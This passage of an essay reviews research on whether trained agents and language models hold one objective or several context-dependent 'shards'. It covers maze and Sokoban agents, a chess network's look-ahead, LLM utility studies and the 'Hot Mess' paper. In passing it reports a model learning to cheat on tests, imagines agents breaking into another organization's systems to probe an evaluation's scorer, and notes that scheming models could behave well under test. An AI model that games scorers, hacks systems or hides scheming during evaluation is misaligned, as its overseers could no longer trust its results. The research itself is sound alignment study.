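Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these maze networks in a project that Turner supervised. The network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. The researchers ran it in random mazes and kept 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside that area and the route to the cheese separated from the route to the corner. They call the point where the routes separate the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others it headed for the corner.

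The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of three distances was larger: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. A statistical model that used all three predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so the model cut wrong guesses by a little over a third.

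An agent with one objective can go to different places depending on distance, so dependence on distance does not by itself show that an agent has several goals. Suppose an agent has a fixed objective in which the cheese is worth 10 points, the corner is worth 8, and each step subtracts 1. If the cheese is 4 steps away and the corner 6, the cheese scores 6 and the corner 2, so the agent goes to the cheese. If the cheese is 12 steps away instead, it scores −2, so the agent goes to the corner.

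The straight-line distance from the decision square is more informative, because the mouse can't walk through walls. An agent with the fixed ranking above would treat two mazes with equal step counts alike, even if the cheese was just behind a wall in one and far across the maze in the other. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance still helped predict the choice after they accounted for steps. They concluded that visual closeness to the cheese activates the pursuit of it.

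The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Leaving out this distance lowers the model's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis on thirteen networks trained with cheese areas of different sizes, the distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. They say they are more confident about the effect of steps.

They also looked for the cheese inside the network. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of them, the high activations followed the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations of these 11 channels with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

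The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value. The agent often went to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese, but this control was only partial. Along the direct route to the chosen square, the average probability of taking the correct step was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1% of the time. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably contains other parts that track it.

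In a further experiment, the researchers recorded how the presence of cheese changed the activations and subtracted that difference while the agent ran. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar "top-right" difference made it more likely to head for the corner. Applying both edits together produced both effects, as one would expect from two separate influences. But separate influences with fixed weights can still add up to one ranking, as the values of cheese and corner do in the example with points. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, so the edit may stop the agent from detecting the cheese without changing its interest in cheese.

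Mini and colleagues read their results as showing that the network pursues "multiple context-dependent goals". One of the researchers wrote in an online discussion that they had looked for shards and thought they had found them. The results show fairly clearly that neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" alone describes this network. They are weaker evidence against a fixed trade-off between the two goals. The study did not identify a search over plans, so it doesn't show that the network plans how to reach either goal.

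### Would a model-based learner want only the cheese?

In the same online discussion, a reader objected that the maze network was too weak to be a fair test. They proposed training DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment, on the same mazes. They predicted that DreamerV3 would learn faster than the original network and find misplaced cheese more often, perhaps always. They offered to bet at even odds that a medium-sized or larger version would reach the cheese more than 90% of the time, and gave about a one-in-five chance that it would do so more than 99% of the time. They expected future algorithms to look even more like pure reward maximizers.

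The researcher agreed that Dreamer would probably learn faster but expected it still to miss some of the cheese. The researcher would be somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. The researcher also denied that the original network was weak, since it reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, as did a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Even a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 area sometimes went to the corner. Both sides made predictions, but the exchange includes no results.

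A better model of the maze helps only if training distinguishes the cheese from the corner. In the first experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the cheese was always in the corner, so both predicted reward equally well and Dreamer would have no evidence to prefer either. The network that Mini and colleagues studied was trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five area. An agent that went to the corner square would usually find nothing there, so a learner that modeled reward could work out that the cheese mattered. The objection is therefore stronger for the second network.

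A 99% success rate would weaken the claim that reinforcement usually produces several competing goals, at least for agents that learn a model of their environment. It would not refute shard theory, since the agent might have one strong cheese shard.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The maze studies concern goals, but other researchers have looked for learned planning. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues argued from behavior that agents trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, had learned to plan. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for planning inside a network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The engine normally combines its network with a tree search, but the researchers studied only the network, which proposes a move after a single pass over the board. Even without the search, it has a rating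 above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

From 900,000 chess puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that the network solves but a smaller version of it doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a black pawn must take it, and White then checkmates with a rook. They count each player's move separately, so the rook's move is the third. If the network chooses the knight move because it leads to checkmate, it should represent the rook's move before it moves the knight.

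To find out, they changed each position slightly so that a different move became better. They then copied activations from the changed position, one square at a time, into the network as it processed the original. They also switched off some of the network's attention, the mechanism that moves information between squares. The table shows how much each intervention reduced the network's preference for the correct first move.

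| Intervention | Fall in log odds of the correct move | What a 50% probability would become |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activations where the third move lands | 1.88 on average | 13% |
| Replace them on the most influential of the other squares | 0.55 on average | 37% |
| Set to zero one attention value linking the third move's square to the first's | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Below 18% |
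| Block attention that could show the consequences of the third move | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | 18% or less |

The attention value is one of about 1.5 million. The researchers also trained a probe, a small model that reads information out of activations, to predict the third move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

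This is strong evidence of look-ahead but little evidence about objectives, because the look-ahead served the same goal in every chess position. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not show that the network compares plans, which the 2019 definition of an optimizer requires. And the network learned by imitating the results of an earlier model's tree search, so it is an indirect test of what reinforcement produces.

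Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested a network on puzzles with alternative lines of play. Disturbing the squares important to one line often made the network choose the other. The network therefore seems to consider more than one plan. Its look-ahead reached as far as the seventh move, although the signal there was weak.

The look-ahead also varied with the position. One attention head in the network mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and played a smaller part in other puzzles. Some heads behaved differently when checkmate was near. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that look-ahead works on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles, but that learned priors, roughly the network's trained leanings toward certain moves, override it.

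These findings fit part of the shard picture, because the output depends on several processes whose influence varies by position. But these processes can all serve the same goal. A chess player may calculate in sharp positions and rely on habit in quiet ones while trying to win in both.

### Planning without a built-in planner

Sokoban gives a more direct test, because researchers have found plans in agents that learned it by reinforcement alone. In the standard version, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these studies mostly use a network called DRC, which runs its layers several times before each move. Training was model-free, so the agents had no built-in planner and fall within the scope Turner set for his claims about reward.

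In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to read from the network which way a box would next move from each square. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When they altered the activations to change the predicted direction, the agent's behavior changed in 49% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all the alternative directions and counted a success if any worked.

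The agent sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When they made the agent wait for six steps before moving, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. The circles seem to give the agent time to plan. A six-step delay loses 0.6 points and finishing a level earns 10, so the delay makes up for the lost points if it raises the chance of finishing by at least six percentage points.

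Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether changing an agent's plan would change its behavior over a whole episode. They built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then edited the network's activations so that its plan favored the long route. With edits to the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box-pushing levels. With random edits of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

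They also watched the network form plans, extending routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels it first planned an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The network's representations of its plans became accurate at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra computing time.

The maze researcher who answered the Dreamer objection thought search was practically ruled out in the maze network, because deep convolutional networks represent search awkwardly. The main Sokoban network is recurrent, so evidence of planning there doesn't contradict this view. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which is a feedforward convolutional network like the maze agent. They say it is still unknown whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

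### Is the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimizer?

The 2024 study distinguished having a plan from searching for one. It defined search as producing several possible plans, evaluating them and picking the one with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. They found no sign that it held several plans at once or gave each plan a value. The benefit of extra thinking also didn't track how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine.

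In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced the mechanism in more detail and reached a different conclusion. Of the 96 channels that hold the network's state, 59 store planned routes. Removing the long-term information from those 59 lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Each route channel stands for a direction, and a high activation on a square means a box or the agent will move in that direction from there.

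The network's weights extend these routes a little at each pass. Obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, both were present at first, but one soon disappeared. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes remained. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four other networks trained from different starting weights.

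The researchers argue that this settles the question of whether agents can be mesa-optimizers. In their view, the activations act as a learned value function that differs from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, but the activations do not represent a route's length. The agent still usually takes the shorter route, because it connects a box to its target sooner. If a route grows by one square from each end on each pass, a six-square route is complete after three passes and a ten-square route after five. The researchers used this dependence on timing to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

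The claim is reasonable but depends on how strictly one reads the 2019 definition. The network represents alternatives and selects among them by strength, but the strengths belong to pieces of routes on particular squares, so the network may never score a plan as a whole. Some of the selection is also arbitrary. In the level with two equally good routes, the network chose down over right because its weights favor down.

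The result matters for the regress even if "mesa-optimizer" is too strong a word. The argument that shard theory ends the regress assumes that trained systems often lack an objective definite enough to compare with the base objective. In this agent, whose designers gave it no planner, researchers found something definite enough that they could say how it differs from the reward. The finding also counts against the suggestion that agents usually contain graders only when designers put them there.

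As far as anyone has tested, the Sokoban planner serves one overall aim, getting boxes onto targets. Within a level it handles local subgoals, such as a route for each box, and it stores later routes while it carries out earlier ones. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output layers, it pursued the same aim in larger levels, solving some that were three to four times larger in area than those it had trained on. But every training level rewarded the same thing, so the planner's single aim may reflect the uniform task. This result doesn't show how an agent would behave if different contexts had reinforced different aims.

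### What result would tell the two pictures apart?

The maze agent has competing goals but has not been shown to search, while the Sokoban agent plans but had no reason in training to develop competing goals. A better test would use one agent that plans and has competing goals. Researchers could train a Sokoban agent in levels with round and square marks. The round marks would nearly always be near the boxes on green floors, and the square marks would nearly always be near them on gray floors, but the reward would be the same for either kind. Researchers could then place a box six pushes from one mark of each kind and change only the color of the floor.

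An agent with one ranking based on marks and distances should choose the same way on green and gray floors. If it chose the round mark 95% of the time on green and 20% of the time on gray, no such ranking would fit. A single objective that also depends on floor color might still fit. To check, researchers could adapt the earlier test of the thirsty agent's evening plans and make this agent commit, while on a gray floor, to a mark it would use later in a green room. If it chose the mark it prefers on gray, a single objective that depends on floor color would not explain the choice.

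Researchers would also need to look inside, as the Sokoban studies do, to see whether both preferences use the same planning machinery.

| Choices between the same outcomes | Planning machinery | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same across contexts | Shared | A search serving one objective, as the critics expect |
| Reverse with context, even in advance | Shared | Shards that use a common planner |
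| Reverse with context, even in advance | None found | Shards without search |

The second row is the "both" answer. The regress would then apply to the agent's objective in each context, but there would be no objective for the agent as a whole. How the result changed with training would also matter, because the critics don't claim that every small network has one objective. They expect objectives to become unified as agents become more capable, so they would predict that the reversals fade with longer and more varied training. The experiments that widened the cheese region offer some support, since location influenced the agent less as the region grew. But they varied the training data and left the agent's capability much the same, so they don't test the effect of greater capability.

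## Do large language models grow more coherent as they grow more capable?

Critics of shard theory expect an agent's objectives to become unified as the agent becomes more capable. Researchers have tested for this trend by comparing weak language models with strong ones. Their results conflict, largely because they have measured different things under the name of coherence.

### Choices that fit one ranking

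The critics' best evidence comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of possible states of the world. The 500 states ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Models could answer only "A" or "B", and they often favor one position, so the researchers presented pairs in both orders and combined the answers.

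They then looked for a utility function that would predict the choices. Their method gives each outcome a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ:

P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time, or 92% if both spreads are 0.5. If a model's choices followed no single ranking, no set of means would predict them well.

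The predictions became more accurate as the models became more capable, and larger models contradicted themselves less. Choosing between each pair of three outcomes by coin toss would produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, a quarter of the time. In the largest models, cycles made up less than 1% of the samples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as an expected-utility maximizer would.

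Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as one would expect from agents that protect their goals.

These results show that a strong model has a fairly stable ranking when asked a question without any context. But the agent with a juice shard and a friendship shard would also pass the test if researchers questioned it only when it was thirsty. Researchers have to vary the context to find out whether a model has one objective or several that depend on context.

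The results also don't show what reinforcement does. The utilities of different developers' models became more alike with scale, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. Shard theory's main claims are about reinforcement, which usually comes after training on text.

### The same choice in another setting

Small changes in the question can change the result a good deal. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A reader who reran a version of the experiment got a ratio of 6.2, which fell to 1.7 when the question spelled out that the people in the option not chosen would die. A similar ratio between Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same in both comparisons.

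The reader suspected that the original wording led models to judge which piece of news was more welcome, not whom to save. One of the original researchers answered that the two wordings describe different states of the world, but agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. The researcher also said that the ratios came much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not hold up when a model may say that it is indifferent. They also gave models an opinion survey and varied only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues can reply that their method does allow for indifference.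 A model that always picks "A" picks each outcome half the time across both orders, so the method assigns the two outcomes equal utility.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of context more directly. They posed the same choices among 50 outcomes to five models in five settings: a bare question, a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post and a video blog script. The models could reason for a few hundred words within the setting before choosing.

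The broad ranking barely changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in two settings. This was partly because saving lives ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above debt, in every setting. Finer differences were less stable, and on average 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also changed, as the table shows.

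| Model | Outcomes that changed rank between some settings | Largest trade-off rate divided by smallest, median pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

The last column compares the highest and lowest of five estimates, so random error alone would put it above 1. Two settings typically differed by less, a factor of about 1.55. But random error is unlikely to explain most of the effect. In a related test of how models rank countries, changing the setting significantly altered 37% of Llama 70B's comparisons, while rewording the prompt altered 10% and changing the randomness of its sampling altered 5%.

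Some of the changes concern the choices that safety researchers care about most. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given region, for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

These results count against the critics' prediction, since the weakest model was the steadiest and the strongest was the least steady. The two Llama models allow the closest comparison of size, and the larger one was also more sensitive to context. But there were only five models, and the two Llama models came from different releases. A more capable model may also be better at working out what a Reddit post usually says, and Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its predictions of what the user expects.

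They also did not ask a model in one setting to make choices for another setting, as in the test of the thirsty agent's evening plans. Without such a test, a single ranking that takes the setting into account could still explain the reversals. For example, a model might consistently hold that a school essay should express a teacher's opinions.

### Would a model work harder for what it prefers?

A ranking of outcomes is a weak kind of objective if it affects only answers to questions about outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for a wider effect in seven models. They first fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and these functions predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a competition. If a model won, a sponsor would fund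 an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

A panel of other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. The panel judged the work for the preferred outcome better 51.2% of the time, with a margin of error that included 50%. The preferred outcome did not clearly produce better work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

Models can do better or worse on these tasks, so the null result is informative. Prompts that stressed the importance of doing well clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, and that work won 77% of comparisons overall. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped. When winning would fund something harmful, models that didn't refuse did worse than models with no sponsor, winning 40.5% of comparisons.

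A preference can be real without affecting effort. A judge may prefer one verdict and write equally careful opinions either way, and developers want models to work well whatever the result. In three of the four groups of outcomes, the high-ranked and low-ranked options both saved lives, so the models may have cared about both. Zhou and Ackerman note that preferences predicted behavior in an earlier experiment by Slama and colleagues, where they matched the models' advice about donations and some of their refusals but had mixed effects on their performance.

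The harmful outcomes may be the most interesting case for shard theory. A consideration that doesn't affect most writing tasks seems to become active when success would do harm. This fits the theory's idea of influences that are active only in certain contexts, though an agent with a single objective that included avoiding harm might behave the same way.

### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

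Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behavior is from the right answer, and variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

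The measure is easiest to understand in the programming tasks, where each piece of code passes or fails a set of tests. If a model passes a test with probability p, its average error is 1 − p. This splits into a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p), so variance makes up a fraction p of the error. A test the model always fails adds only bias, and one it passes half the time adds equal amounts of squared bias and variance.

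Suppose a weak model never passes one test and passes another half the time. Its total error is 1.5 and its variance is 0.25, so its error-incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, is 17%. A stronger model that passes both tests half the time has a total error of 1 and a variance of 0.5, so its error-incoherence is 50%. The stronger model makes fewer errors but looks less coherent by this measure, which doesn't take into account what either model is trying to do.

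Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family) on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random part of its error.

Harder tasks usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The attempts that ran longer than the median were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument may be able to make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can, in which case the result would reflect the questions more than the models.

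The effect of size is mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that as Google's Gemma 3 models grew, the random share of their error fell on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest.

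*The Hot Mess of AI* includes an experiment on mesa-optimizers, in which networks of different sizes were trained to imitate, step by step, an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. RobertM objects that a small network misses the lowest point because it lacks ability, not because it has a different goal. Its bias is therefore weak evidence about whether more capable systems would have the wrong goal.

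Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI systems doing complex work will probably fail in ways that serve no stable goal. In a blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. Random errors can sometimes be averaged away. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and its share of the error from 75% to 23%. An agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

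They also divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's average behavior and the training objective, and one between the training objective and the objective its developers intended. These correspond roughly to inner and outer alignment. They worry that where developers specify the objective poorly, the second gap will become the main source of error as models improve, because the other sources shrink. Their view that failures will mostly be random therefore doesn't extend to models trained on the wrong objective.

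RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence", because the measure would rate a rock as perfectly coherent. It would rate a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 as almost completely incoherent, though that model hardly ever errs. A commenter under the post added that good players of some games randomize on purpose, and the measure would count their skill as noise. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even the real failures have different causes and need different fixes.

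One of the paper's authors accepted part of this, saying that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

Another commenter defended the link to goals, arguing that an agent that is good at pursuing the wrong goal will usually know which action serves it best, so it should fail in the same way each time. The CoinRun agent that ran past misplaced coins to the end of the level failed this way. If strong models fail at random, that is some evidence that they aren't skillfully pursuing one wrong goal. RobertM answered that a scheming model would behave well during tests, so the only errors researchers saw would be random ones.

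### Why the measurements disagree

The studies hold different things fixed, so the same model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

| Study | What changes | What counts as coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | The outcomes on offer | Choices fit one ranking |
| Trhlik and colleagues | The writing task around the choice | The ranking stays the same |
| Zhou and Ackerman | What success would bring about | Better work for preferred outcomes |
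| Hägele and colleagues | Random variation between attempts | Errors repeat |

A person who always wants to reach the summit but sometimes slips would fit one ranking perfectly and still make random errors. The juice-and-friendship agent is the opposite case if it always chooses the kitchen when it is thirsty and always visits its friend after a message. It never varies within a context, so any error it makes there is pure bias, but no ranking of the plans alone fits its choices.

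*The Hot Mess of AI* therefore doesn't refute the finding that larger models have more consistent preferences. It also doesn't directly support shard theory, which predicts differences between contexts, not between repeated attempts in the same context. The comparison by Trhlik and colleagues comes closest to addressing the disagreement about shards, and it found one broad ranking with many local exceptions. The models have something close to a single objective when they compare outcomes as far apart as nuclear war and a small debt, but which of two lives they would save depends on where someone asks.

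### Do models pursue reward itself?

A model can have consistent goals without reward being one of them. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which training strengthened a behavior it did not reward. The researchers prompted a model to cheat on its tasks, discarded every answer in which it cheated, and trained it on the remaining honest answers without the prompt to cheat. The model then cheated more than it had before training.

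Only honest results were approved in training, but the reasoning before them contained more discussion of cheating than usual. The researchers concluded that training strengthened this reasoning along with the honest answers. The chisel picture predicts this, whereas someone who expected training to select only for good outcomes would have predicted no increase in cheating.

Commenters disagreed about how much credit shard theory deserved. One thought that anyone who considered how policy-gradient training works could have expected the result, and that the useful part of shard theory is mostly an explanation of such training for safety researchers. This commenter also complained that broad claims about the theory's novelty distract from the more interesting question of how much the order of events in training matters. Another thought that safety researchers already understood the training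 method but had neglected the possibility that careful use of reward could shape an agent's goals.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to cheat without any reward for cheating, but it doesn't show that the model wants reward. A habit of checking what the tests require, active only in tasks that have tests, would produce the same behavior.

The same problem of interpretation would arise if agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another organization's systems, mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

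This is what one would expect from agents that care about their score. But in an evaluation, learning how the scorer works is also a way to find out what the task requires. An agent with a strong tendency to pass tests when tested would behave similarly, and might show no interest in scores when writing a letter for someone. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether the same agents look for a scorer in work that nobody scores.

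The writing competition offers some evidence against a general drive to win. A model that cared mainly about its score should already have been doing its best, yet most models wrote better when the prompt urged them to try hard. They also wrote worse when winning would do harm. But the competition's prize was unrelated to the reward the models received in training, so a model could have cared about that reward and ignored the competition.

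This evidence is consistent with Turner's view that agents may care about reward somewhat without basing most of their decisions on it. It does not show how much of a model's behavior depends on an interest in scores.

### Can current models tell us about future ones?

Many critics wouldn't change their minds if every current language model turned out to be a collection of contextual habits, because their argument is about systems that can plan over long periods and solve new problems. They expect such systems to need stable goals. A commenter under RobertM's post wrote that this argument doesn't depend on how any existing AI works. A data center full of AI geniuses will have to cooperate and pursue long-term goals consistently to achieve anything, whether the ability to do so comes from larger models, new training methods or the software around a model.

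Another commenter thought that AI companies are already working toward this kind of coherence, since they measure progress partly by how long a task a model can complete. On this view, the evidence that models become less coherent during long tasks shows a defect that developers are trying hard to fix.

Hägele and colleagues reply that systems that act as optimizers are very rare among all possible systems, so nobody should expect one without considerable effort. RobertM quotes the language model Claude Opus 4.5, which responded that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, and training finds them anyway. The point seems right, and it matches Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments about scheming.

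Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a better reason to pay attention to current models. He expects measured trends in the types of error models make to predict how superintelligent systems will fail better than thought experiments do. But those predictions depend on the quality of the measurements, and in the paper the trend with model size changes direction depending on how difficult the questions are.

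Much of the disagreement is about what a long task requires. Completing a month of work takes an aim that lasts for a month, but the worker can have a different aim the next month. One commenter under RobertM's post drew a similar distinction between the ability to direct many actions toward one task and how well all of an agent's activities fit together. Google can do far more than it could with ten employees, but its parts probably work together less well toward a single purpose. Longer tasks are good evidence that an agent has a definite objective during each one, but weaker evidence that it has the same objective in all of them.

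In an earlier exchange about shard theory, a critic drew conclusions about future AI systems from human behavior. A shard theorist objected that such an analogy is useful only when the same cause operates in both cases. The cause shard theory proposed for brains and trained networks is that both begin more or less at random and learn through small local updates. The critic replied that nobody can tell which view is right until researchers have studied a generally intelligent AI or developed a formal theory of one. Until then, both sides are generalizing from people or from language models, and both may be the wrong comparison.

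The idea of a shared cause suggests how much weight a measurement deserves. If developers build the next model by the methods they used for the last, its preferences will probably respond to context in similar ways. If they add a planner with an explicit score, or train agents for months on a single objective, the earlier measurements will be much less informative. This limit also applies to the critics' evidence. Critics who dismiss the shifting preferences of current models as irrelevant to future ones can't cite the falling number of preference cycles as evidence about those future models.

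The shard theorist also expected dangerous agency to come mostly from the structures people build around models, such as programs that prompt a model repeatedly and carry out its decisions. Such a program could keep an agent's goal the same across contexts by repeating it in every prompt, even if the model's own preferences kept shifting. The four studies in the table tested models without such a program, except in some of the programming tasks, where the goal stayed the same throughout.
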